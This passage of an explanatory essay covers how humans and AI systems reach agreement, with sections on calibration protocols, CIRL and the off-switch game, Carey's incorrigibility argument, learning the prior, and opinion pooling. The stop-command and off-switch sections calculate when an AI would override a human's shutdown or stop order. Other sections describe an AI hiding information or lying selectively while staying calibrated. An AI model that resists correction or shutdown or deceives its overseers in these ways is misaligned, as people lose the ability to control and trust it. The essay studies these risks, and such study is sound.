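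With *n* parties, Collina and colleagues put one of them at the centre. The central party must be calibrated given each other party's last figure separately, and the others need only be calibrated given the central party's figure. The limit becomes 2*n*/(ε²δ) rounds. Requiring every party to be calibrated given everyone else's figures at once would be infeasible, because ten parties using ten bands each can produce ten billion combinations.

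### When is agreement also accurate?

Conversation calibration guarantees that talking doesn't increase the error, but the parties can still agree without combining what they know, as Alice and Bob did with their dice. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two random bits. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and the event occurs if the bits differ. Both say 1/2 every time and are perfectly calibrated.

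In other cases, a longer conversation does combine the two sides' information. Suppose a water sample is contaminated (1) or clean (0), equally often. Bob's meter adds an error of 0 or 1 to this value, also equally often. Alice knows the error but cannot see the meter.

| | Meter reads 0 | Meter reads 1 | Meter reads 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
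| Alice's first figure | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Bob's reply | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Alice's second figure | 0 | 0 or 1, always correct | 1 | 0 |

The meter's error by itself is unrelated to contamination, so Alice's first figure is uninformative. When Bob reports 1/2, she learns that his meter reads 1 and can subtract the error. No formula that combined their first figures could do this. Collina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that interaction is sometimes necessary.

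The first protocol would have missed it, because that protocol stops at the first agreement, and Alice and Bob both say 1/2 on half of the days. In *Collaborative Prediction* the parties talk for a fixed number of rounds instead. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that early agreement can be unreliable more generally. In its examples, two bits of communication would be enough for the agents to choose the best action, and they agree on an action within two steps. But they often stop agreeing as they continue, and the number of steps they need to reach a lasting agreement grows with the number of things each might have observed.

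*Collaborative Prediction* guarantees accuracy under two conditions. The first, which replaces conversation calibration, requires each party to use its information well. We group the days by the party's own prediction and the other party's last prediction. Within each group, no simple rule based on the party's information may predict better than the party did. This excludes the kind of deference that the earlier algorithm allowed.

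The second is a *weak learning* condition. If some rule that uses both parties' information predicts better than a constant, then some rule that uses only one party's information must also predict at least slightly better than a constant. The two random bits violate this condition because neither bit alone improves the prediction.

If both conditions hold and the parties have settled on figures that satisfy the first for both of them, those figures are as accurate as the best joint rule. Suppose a joint rule were more accurate overall. It would then be more accurate on some group of days with the same agreed figure, and so would beat a constant on those days. By the weak learning condition, one party would have a rule of its own that also beat a constant on those days, but the first condition rules that out.

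Collina and colleagues prove that linear rules, which add up the available measurements with fixed weights, satisfy the weak learning condition if the weights are limited in size. The parties can then predict as well as the best such rule for their pooled information. That rule may still predict much worse than the information allows. For the two random bits, the best linear rule also predicts 1/2 every time. Progress can also be slow. For two Bayesians with a correct common prior, the result gives a bound on their shortfall that shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

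### Tests with neural networks and language models

In April 2025, Collina and colleagues listed experiments as future work and expected realistic trials with people to be difficult. Shi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, have since tested conversation calibration between machines.

Two agents had to find the way through a maze of 36 cells, and each saw a different half of the map. At each step they exchanged either a proposed move or a probability for every possible move. Small neural networks trained on the task solved more mazes with each of four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but did not improve steadily when they exchanged moves.

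The researchers then introduced two distortions that are common in language models: they exaggerated the networks' confidence and pulled each report towards the previous speaker's, as a sycophant would. The networks' success collapsed. A correction fitted to cases with known answers restored nearly all of it, provided that it also took the previous speaker's figure into account. For example, if a sycophant adds half of the previous speaker's distance from 0.5 to her own figure, a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.75 after she hears 0.8, but 0.55 after she hears 0.4. A listener therefore needs to know what she had just heard to recover her belief.

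The results for language models are weaker. Shi and colleagues tested four of OpenAI's models on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, stating probabilities worked no better than naming moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked only slightly better. After four rounds, probabilities corrected using 100 other mazes led to at least twice the success rate of uncorrected ones. All four models still did far worse than the small trained networks.

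Much of that gain may have nothing to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the fitted correction did slightly better, which is the main evidence that the models learned more from it than to avoid rare moves.

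Two of the models also sent each other their full responses, and they solved almost no mazes. But GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map. Wei Dai's advice to exchange evidence instead of probabilities depends on the listener being able to use the evidence, which these models apparently could not do.

The experiment measured how many mazes the agents solved, not how often they agreed. The language models also did not learn from their own record. The researchers fitted the correction themselves, using mazes whose solutions they knew.

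### Questions with no usable record

Conversation calibration is a property of a long series of cases, so it can't settle a single one. Collina and colleagues have a theorem about single conversations, but it assumes two Bayesians who share a correct prior. For a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, there are no earlier cases to count. We could look at the parties' records on other questions, but a forecaster can be calibrated over a whole record and wrong about one kind of case within it. If she says 0.7 for a hundred cases, and the event happens in 45 of the first fifty and 25 of the last fifty, she is perfectly calibrated overall, but her forecasts are 20 percentage points too low for the first half and 20 too high for the second.

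The same problem affects rare cases within a long series. The theorem allows the parties to disagree on a share δ of days and doesn't limit which days those are. If δ is 1% and one day in a thousand is an emergency, they could disagree in every emergency.

Late outcomes slow the protocol down, because the parties must see each one before the next case begins. The problem is more serious when the parties' decision determines whether they see the outcome at all. The inspectors learn where the fault was only if someone digs. If they agree to leave a road alone, they may never find out that they were wrong, and their record will contain only the pipes they thought worth digging up. Collina and colleagues assume that both parties observe the outcome every day, whatever they decide.

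For value judgements, it may be unclear what to record as the outcome. A person and an AI system could predict whether an answer is harmful, but they need a way to determine afterwards whether it was. If they use a panel's majority vote, both might become well calibrated and agree closely about how the panel will vote, while the person still thinks the panel is wrong. The version with actions also leaves disagreements about values unresolved, since both parties evaluate the actions with the human's utility function.

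### Parties who are not calibrated, or not honest

The theorem needs both parties to be calibrated, and Collina and colleagues can guarantee this only for the machine. Suppose an event happens half the time and neither party knows anything more about it. The machine predicts 0.5, and a pessimistic doctor always replies with a number 0.2 higher than the machine's. They will repeat 0.5 and 0.7 forever. Half of the proof still holds, since each of the machine's predictions is at least as accurate as the doctor's last one, but her next reply is less accurate again.

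A correction like the one in the maze experiment would help the machine, which could learn to treat this doctor's 0.7 as 0.5. Its predictions would improve, but the two would still disagree because the doctor would still believe 0.7. Other researchers have given up agreement as the goal. The protocol in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) lets users set rules for the collaboration and enforces them by controlling which sets of possible answers the AI system offers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that turning an agreed belief into such a set is not straightforward when the set must also ensure, for example, that the pair does better than either party alone.

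In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues note that their protocols assume honesty, and that a capable AI system might deceptively steer the outcome towards its own goals. Calibration offers some protection, since the record will expose a system that regularly predicts 0.9 for events that happen half the time. But a system can withhold information and stay calibrated. If it could distinguish 80% cases from equally common 20% cases but predicted 0.5 for all of them, it would be perfectly calibrated. The requirement that each party make good use of its own information rules this out in theory, but the human can't check that the system meets it without seeing the information the system is hiding.

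An AI system could also tell the truth almost always but lie in the cases that matter most to it. The guarantees concern averages, so a few false figures hardly affect them. The algorithm's total error limit over 10,000 days is about 200, which allows about 200 predictions to be as wrong as possible.

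## What if the AI misjudges the human's prior?

People rarely tell an AI system their probabilities. They give it orders, show it how to do things and stop it when it goes wrong, and the system has to work out what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game, called CIRL, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, which gives a value to each combination of situation and actions, so the robot has to learn it by watching her.

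### Where the game assumes a shared prior

The game starts with a random draw from a distribution *P*<sub>0</sub>. The draw sets the starting situation and a number θ that determines what the human values. Only the human sees θ, but she and the robot both know *P*<sub>0</sub>, so it is a common prior over what she might want.

In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. She would prefer the robot to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, over 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. But if she makes two paperclips because she values them slightly more, the robot may overestimate θ. If it started with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumes that she makes whatever she values most, it concludes that θ is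 above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. She does better to make one of each. Those two items are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but they lead the robot to make 50 of each, which is worth 3.2 more to her than 90 paperclips.

She has to know the robot's prior to see that she needs to teach in this way. Suppose she thinks the robot considers only values of θ between 0.4 and 0.6. She then expects it to infer an average θ of 0.55 if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each is still the best choice for that average. So she makes two paperclips, and if the robot started from the full range, she gets 90 more paperclips.

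Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their optimal pair of strategies is the best the human and the AI can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They add that a real system would also have to handle coordination failures. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game and drops the assumption that the human is rational. The method still assumes she has full information, so she always knows what she wants.

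### A stop command that does not stop

Now suppose that the human is unsure too. An AI system gives an action a 0.99 probability of being good, and the human gives it 0.5. She looks into it and says stop. Both parties think her verdict is wrong 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. A stop is therefore 19 times as likely if the action is bad, so each party divides its odds that the action is good by 19.

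| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the action is good, before | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Odds before | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after the stop | 5.2 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Probability after | 0.84 | 0.05 |

The AI has understood her and updated correctly, and it still thinks she is probably wrong. If it acts on its own probability, it will carry on whenever

prior odds that the action is good > (loss if bad ÷ gain if good) × (1 − *e*) / *e*,

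where *e* is the human's error rate. With equal stakes and *e* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19, so any prior above 0.95 overrides her. If a bad action did six times as much harm as a good one did good, the AI would need odds of 114 to 1, and it would stop. A second verdict from an independent inspector would also bring its probability down, to about 0.22. The same person saying stop again would add little.

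The AI's prior also affects whether it lets her interfere at all. The inventors of CIRL took up this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. A robot that knows its estimate of the action's value may be wrong has a reason to wait, because her decision tells it something. With a gain of 1 from a good action, a loss of 1 from a bad one and a human who errs 5% of the time, these are the expected values:

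| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

At 0.99, the AI expects to lose 0.04 by letting her control the switch, while she expects, by her own prior, to lose 0.45 if it doesn't let her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The same robot can therefore be safe with a human it considers reliable and unsafe with one it considers less reliable.

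### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that an AI's uncertainty doesn't protect against mistakes it is not uncertain about. In his games, the human recommends an action and the AI decides. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, which are equally likely, and a safe action is worth 1. In one game in ten, a programming sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54. The AI then chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of all games, the AI has this error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than she can gain from the other games, where she gets at most 2.

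Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. Carey then tried several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the AI to shut down when told to. This restores a positive average of 0.9, unless the AI can take a route on which the command is unavailable.
- They can reward it for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly.
- They can pay it exactly what it would have expected to gain by continuing. It then accepts the command if avoiding it costs slightly more, and avoids it if doing so brings a slight benefit.

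All of these games use a sign error. Carey says that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification", which is true, but the prior would have to be very wrong. In the first game, the human picks at random less than 1% of the time, so she is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, and the risky action can lose 51 compared with the safe one but gain only 1. By the formula above, the AI would ignore her only if its odds against θ being 1 were above about 10,000 to 1. For the stop command, the threshold was only 19 to 1 because the human was less reliable and the stakes were equal. Enough independent verdicts from the human would also correct a wrong prior, unless it rules out the truth entirely, but they would not correct the sign error.

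Carey explains that the earlier guarantees fail here because they assume the AI has the correct posterior. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which the AI obeys for a fixed number of steps while checking whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the model doesn't predict them, the AI defers to her from then on. This would work well against the wrong prior in the stop example. The AI expects her to say stop about 6% of the time, but if her prior is right, she will say it half the time. Over twenty actions, the AI would expect about one stop and hear about ten. Carey objects that other errors would pass the check. If the AI can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one, its predictions of her orders will look perfect. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function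 and the list of actions are all wrong.

The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* accepts that this is a real problem but replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and notes that Carey's paper did not lead people to give up on CIRL. The post instead examines three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that the robot loses nothing by asking her. If there are more rounds, for example, a robot that lets her switch it off loses the chance to learn and act later.

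The reply is fair about bugs, though Carey's point was about how much has to be right, and one small module is easier to get right than a whole prior. The reply also doesn't cover the case in which nobody has made a mistake. If rationality permits more than one prior, the AI's 0.99 may be as reasonable as the human's 0.5, and careful programming would not remove the conflict.

### Evidence or starting point?

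In the stop example, the AI knew how reliable the human's verdict was. Suppose instead that she says only that she now gives the action a probability of 0.05. The AI's conclusion should then depend on what it thinks her prior was.

| Prior the AI attributes to her | Evidence she must have seen | AI's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,881 to 1 against | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 171 to 1 against | 0.37 |
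| 0.5 | 19 to 1 against | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.99 |

If an AI wrongly assumes that it shares a prior with a human, it credits her with evidence she never saw and obeys her. If it instead mistakes her view for the product of a pessimistic prior, it ignores the evidence she does have. Nayebi's protocol avoids this ambiguity about whether her view comes from her prior or her evidence by assuming that the agents know each other's partitions and can sample from each other's priors.

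Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, studied people who can't observe each other's priors and must choose whose opinion to ask for. They have to choose between sources who are well informed and sources they understand well. Suppose two engineers estimate how long a repair will take. Each combines a private measurement, with error variance *s*, with her own prior, which has a variance of 1 around some typical figure. If we know that figure only with error variance *v*, the measurement we can recover from her estimate has an error variance of

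*s* + *s*²*v*.

The first engineer measures well (*s* = 1), but we know little about her prior (*v* = 3), so her total is 4. The second measures less well (*s* = 2), but we know her prior better (*v* = 0.25), so her total is 3 and we should ask her. Sethi and Yildiz note that each opinion also reveals something about the prior of the person who holds it. If we listen to the first engineer until *v* falls to 1, her total drops to 2 and she becomes the better source. An AI system that works with one person for years could learn their prior this way, but a system that meets a new user every few minutes could not.

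Knowing each other better doesn't always end the disagreement. In an earlier model from Sethi and Yildiz's *Public Disagreement* (2009), people with different priors talk until everyone's beliefs are public, and they can still disagree at the end.

The human could avoid the ambiguity by following Wei Dai's advice and reporting her evidence instead of her conclusion. If the AI judged that evidence as she did, it would move to 0.84. That would be correct given the AI's own prior, but it wouldn't help her if she wants the AI to stop.

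### The price of being understood

Words, like probabilities, are ambiguous, but with words a little extra communication can overcome a difference in priors. Juba, Kalai and colleagues, in *Compression without a common prior*, considered a speaker who wants to convey one of many possible messages in as few bits as possible. With a common prior, she could number the messages from most to least likely and send "7" for the seventh. If the listener's ranking differs even slightly, he may get every message wrong.

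Their method allows the speaker's prior, *p*, and the listener's prior, *q*, to differ by up to a factor of α on any meaning. The speaker and listener share a dictionary that lists the possible meanings of every expression. The speaker chooses the shortest expression for which her intended meaning is more than α² times as likely, under *p*, as any of that expression's other meanings. The listener picks the expression's most likely meaning under *q*.

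Suppose a speaker wants to say that a valve is faulty. She gives this a probability of 0.5, against 0.4 for a joint and 0.1 for a gauge, and α is 2, so the listener's probabilities are within a factor of 2 of hers. She can safely use a short phrase that could mean the valve or the gauge, because 0.5 is more than four times 0.1. The listener gives the valve at least 0.25 and the gauge at most 0.2, so he understands her. If the phrase could mean the valve or the joint, he might think the joint is more likely, so she has to use a longer one.

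The cost follows from a count. Fewer than α²/*p*(*m*) other messages are likely enough to be confused with *m*, and a random string of about log<sub>2</sub>(α²/*p*(*m*)) bits separates *m* from them. On average, the speaker needs at most

*H*(*p*) + 2 log<sub>2</sub> α + 2

bits, where *H*(*p*), the entropy of *p*, is roughly what she would need with a common prior. If the two priors differ by a factor of up to 50, the extra cost is about 13 bits, however many messages there are. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that one-way communication without errors can't do much better. If the parties accept a misunderstanding one time in ten, about 10 extra bits are enough, and if the listener can reply, the cost falls to roughly log<sub>2</sub> α bits at most, or about 6. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012) notes that agreeing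 on a common prior first would be very wasteful for a single message.

The result has three conditions:

- Neither party may rule out a message that the other thinks possible, because no finite α would then cover the difference.
- The speaker must know α, or at least a safe upper limit. If she underestimates it, the listener may misunderstand her without either of them noticing.
- Both must have the same dictionary, which the method builds from shared random numbers. According to Braverman and Juba, the known methods that do without a perfectly shared random string cost far more, with an overhead that grows in proportion to the entropy.

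Juba and colleagues add that their model treats all misunderstandings as equally serious, though in practice some are worse than others. The parties may also adapt over repeated conversations. Brochhagen argues in *Signaling Under Uncertainty* that ambiguity is useful because it lets people without a common prior adjust their language to each other.

The result means that a person and an AI system can understand each other even if their priors differ, but it doesn't make either believe what the other says. For example, the AI that heard "stop" understood the message perfectly, but that didn't make it believe the person.

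### Giving the AI the human's prior

If the difference in priors causes the trouble, developers could try to build an AI system that starts from the human's prior. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in *Learning the prior* (2020).

Developers usually fit a neural network to past data and then apply it to new questions. Where the data don't settle an answer, the network's answer depends on details of the training method, such as a preference for small weights. Christiano regards this as a strange implicit prior, far from what a person would believe after absorbing the same data. People can't correct it on questions whose answers they can't check. He also worries that if the network's prior is poor, training may produce a network that works by simulating an agent with a better one. That agent might predict well only as a means to some other goal, and stop predicting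 well when its predictions could no longer be checked.

His procedure has five steps:

1. Propose a text *Z* of background assumptions, which might contain general rules, facts and estimates.
2. Ask people how plausible *Z* is before they see the data. Call their answer Prior(*Z*).
3. Ask people to predict the answer *y* to single questions *x* from the past data, taking *Z* for granted, and train a network *f* to imitate them.
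4. Search for the text with the highest score, log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*), where the sum runs over the past data.
5. Give people that text, ask them to answer a random sample of the new questions, and train a network to answer the rest as they would.

The score is Bayes' rule in logarithms. Suppose a person thinks it 90% likely that all nine sections of a pipe fail equally often, and 10% likely that the two sections under the road fail twice as often as the others. The chance that a fault is under the road is 2/9 on the first assumption and 4/11 on the second. Of 50 past faults, 18 were under the road, which is 11.5 times as probable on the second assumption. Her prior odds were 9 to 1 for the first assumption, so the odds are now about 1.3 to 1 for the second. She would have reached the same odds by reading all the records, but this procedure doesn't require anyone to read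 more than one at a time. Discarding the first assumption at such close odds would be a mistake, and Christiano allows *Z* to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for an estimate.

If the procedure worked, the person and the AI system would have a common prior by design. But Aumann's theorem would apply only if they also knew they had it, as Lederman pointed out.

Christiano notes that searching over long texts may be much harder than training a network directly, and that developers will not use a method that gives worse results. A person who reads a few pages of assumptions also won't predict as well as someone who has practised on the data for years. To address this, he suggests letting *Z* grow to the size of a library and having AI systems help people use it, for instance by debating a question and citing short passages. But a text of that size might have to exist only as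 the output of another network, which people would also have to trust. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that *Z* might have to look much like the weights of a neural network to compete with one, and that the proposal may in some sense only restate the original problem.

Other commenters raised the problem of rare failures. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on *N* human answers, then answers 10*N* more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10*N*) each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only average quality and that developers would need another way to handle such failures. Another commenter asked how anyone could safely use networks to learn a good prior when the networks' own prior might be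 dangerous.

Later writers have mostly clarified the idea. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents a simplified version and calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior* works through the problems Geoffrey Irving raised in a follow-up proposal. The discussion below it suggests that the approach needs either wide enough safety margins or a way to find out what a model knows and restrict it to acting on the part people can read.

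### When the human's prior is the worse one

An AI system that adopts a person's prior also adopts the errors in it. For example, people overestimated how long Pharaohs reigned but GPT-4 did not, and a system trained to share people's priors would lose that accuracy.

How much this matters depends on what else the parties have to go on. In the stop example, using the human's prior means obeying her verdict, and using the AI's prior means always going ahead. With equal stakes, the average values are:

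| | AI is right (99% of such actions are good) | Human is right (50% are good) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI's prior | 0.98 | 0 |
| Use the human's prior | 0.94 | 0.45 |

Using the human's prior loses 0.04 if it is wrong, and using the AI's prior loses 0.45 if it is wrong. The AI's prior is therefore the better choice only for someone who is at least 92% sure that it is right. This threshold is high partly because the human checks each action and is right 95% of the time. Suppose instead that nobody can check, and that the AI gives a medical treatment a 0.9 chance of doing good while the human gives it 0.3. Using her prior means never treating anyone, which loses 0.8 per patient if the AI is right. Using the AI's prior loses 0.4 per patient if she is right. The AI's prior would then be the better choice even if it had only a 40% chance of being right.

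Christiano's procedure limits the damage from a misjudged prior when there is plenty of data, because enough evidence outweighs most differences in priors. A bad prior does lasting harm only if it rules out the truth or there is too little data to correct it.

Questions with little data can also be the ones people disagree about most, as the sceptics and the concerned participants did about an AI catastrophe. Before developers could give an AI system a human prior on such a question, they would have to decide whose prior to use.

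## Can they agree on what to do while their beliefs differ?

Two parties don't always need to settle whose prior to use, because the same action can be best under different probabilities. Suppose A thinks the probability of a leak under a road is 0.7 and B thinks it is 0.9. If the benefit of fixing a real leak equals the loss from digging up a sound pipe, digging is the better choice at any probability above 0.5. A and B can therefore agree to dig without resolving their disagreement about the probability.

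In general, an action is worth taking when its probability of success exceeds loss / (gain + loss). If the loss from digging up a sound pipe were four times the gain from fixing a leak, the threshold would be 0.8, and the same two people would disagree about whether to dig.

New evidence can also end such an agreement. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a test comes back dry, a result four times as likely without a leak as with one. A's probability of a leak falls from 0.7 to 0.37, and B's from 0.9 to 0.69. They now favor different actions, even though they interpret the test the same way.

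In Nayebi's framework, we can represent the choice of what to do with an objective that is 1 in the states where digging is the best action and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is the probability that digging is best, which is still 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B. They count as disagreeing when ε = 0.1 and as agreeing when ε = 0.2, but with ε = 0.2, two people at 0.4 and 0.6 would also count as agreeing, even though they want to do different things. To test for agreement on actions, we would have to round each expected value to 0 or 1 at the threshold before comparing them.

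### Pooling two opinions

If the probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the parties can agree to act on a single figure calculated from both. Statisticians call this *opinion pooling*. Suppose A says 0.9 and B says 0.6. *Linear pooling* takes the average, 0.75. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds. A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1, so with equal weights the pooled odds are √(9 × 1.5), or about 3.67 to 1. This is a probability of about 0.79.

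According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, but logarithmic pooling typically does even better on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. If one party says 0.5 and the other says 0.01, the linear pool is 0.26 and the logarithmic pool is 0.09.

The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose A and B, at 0.9 and 0.6, see a result that is nine times as likely if there is no leak. They can pool their opinions and then update the pooled figure, or each update and then pool.

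| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Update first, then pool | 0.32 | 0.29 |

If the threshold for digging were 0.3, parties who used linear pooling would dig or not depending on whether they pooled before or after updating on the evidence. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result in either order, because the evidence divides both parties' odds by nine and therefore the pooled odds too. This works for any weights that add up to 1. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that logarithmic pooling is the only rule with this property among those whose figure for each state depends only on that state and the parties' probabilities for it. But the property requires both parties to give the evidence the same likelihoods, and *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that it doesn't apply when each party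 brings separate data.

Logarithmic pooling has a different flaw, which is that its result can depend on how the possibilities are grouped. Suppose A thinks a leak has an 80% chance of coming from a joint, 10% from a valve and 10% from something else, while B gives the joint 10%, the valve 80% and something else 10%. Both give "something else" 10%, but the logarithmic pool over the three causes gives it 15%. If they first combine the joint and the valve into one possibility, the pool gives it 10%. Linear pooling gives 10% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports that no formula can pass both this test and the test of order. It also reports that some statisticians reply that a pooled figure needn't behave like a belief, because nobody holds it.

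Both rules can go badly wrong if the parties haven't talked first. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin gives an example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). Two people each draw a ball in private from an urn with few white balls, say one in ten, and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, both rules also give 10%. But only someone who drew a white ball would say 10%, so both drew white and the total was certainly even. They would have realized this if they had heard each other's estimates.

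Logarithmic pooling does better than linear pooling when each party has ruled out something different. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses such cases as "complementary ignorance". Suppose Alice knows that horse 1 will lose a three-horse race, Bob knows that horse 2 will lose, and each gives the other two horses even chances. The linear pool gives horse 3 a probability of 0.5. The logarithmic pool rules out anything that either party rules out, so it correctly gives horse 3 a probability of 1. But if Alice were mistaken about horse 1, the logarithmic pool would still give that horse a probability of 0.

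Neither rule determines how much weight each party gets. At a threshold of 0.8, A (at 0.9) wants to dig and B (at 0.6) doesn't. They dig under linear pooling if A's weight is above 0.67, and under logarithmic pooling if it is above 0.55. The parties therefore have to agree on the weights, and each, judging by their own beliefs, would like to have all the weight. If they have a record of past questions, they can use it to set the weights. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives an algorithm that adjusts the weights as outcomes come in and does nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed weights. Without a record, they have to negotiate. Even after they agree, B would act on the pooled 0.79 but still believe 0.6.

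### One policy for two principals

If the parties also want different things, pooling their beliefs can lead to a choice that both consider worse than an alternative. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for two *principals*, the people whose interests it serves. In the paper's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing its colour. The example works equally well if the robot sees the weather instead. Alice gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about the weather for its own sake.

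If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the cake to Alice when it rains and to Bob when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that pooled their beliefs into one probability and gave their interests equal weight would split the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. Each principal would then expect 7 less than under the weather-based plan. Critch and Russell prove that no other fixed weights would help. Apart from ties, a robot with fixed weights divides the cake the same way whatever the weather.

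Economists had found the same conflict in a more general form. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts proofs by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin that if a group has a single probability and a single utility function, and follows every preference its members share, then disagreement about beliefs makes one member a dictator.

Critch and Russell ask what the agent should do instead. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each principal's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs. Harsanyi showed that when the principals share a prior, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. The more general result follows in four steps, where *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the initial weights.

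1. The agent can choose between policies by lot, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a region without dents. At any point on the outer edge of this region, some weighted sum *w*<sub>A</sub>*E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub>*E*<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub>] is as large as it can be. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises such a sum.
2. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over everything the agent might observe, of *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) · *E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub> | *o*], where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability she gave to the observation *o*. The same holds for Bob.
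3. The agent can choose a different action after each observation, so it can maximise each part of the sum separately. After observing *o*, it maximises *w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) · *E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub> | *o*] + *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*) · *E*<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub> | *o*].
4. The principals' weights are now in the ratio *w*<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) : *w*<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>(*o*).

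The agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so she gets all of it. If they made the same forecasts for the next day and it rained again, the ratio would be 81 to 1. If the next day were dry instead, the ratio would return to 1 to 1.

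A small difference in belief may not change what the robot does. Alice gets the whole cake only if her weight is more than twice Bob's. If she had given rain a probability of 0.6 and Bob had given it 0.4, rain would make the ratio of their weights 1.5 to 1, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer the split, since each would expect only 18 from the bet.

The weights change by the same arithmetic as the probabilities of two competing theories, but the agent never merges Alice's and Bob's beliefs into a joint opinion. It uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person.

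The result is uncomfortable if the two principals are a person and an AI system that predicts better than she does. Suppose they start with equal weights, and each day the AI assigns probability 0.6 to what actually happens while the person assigns it 0.5. After 30 days, the AI's weight is about 237 times hers. She has lost nearly all her influence over what the agent aims for, only because her forecasts were worse. She might well have accepted this arrangement at the start, because by her own probabilities the ratio of the AI's weight to hers would stay the same on average.

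### Will the loser keep the bargain?

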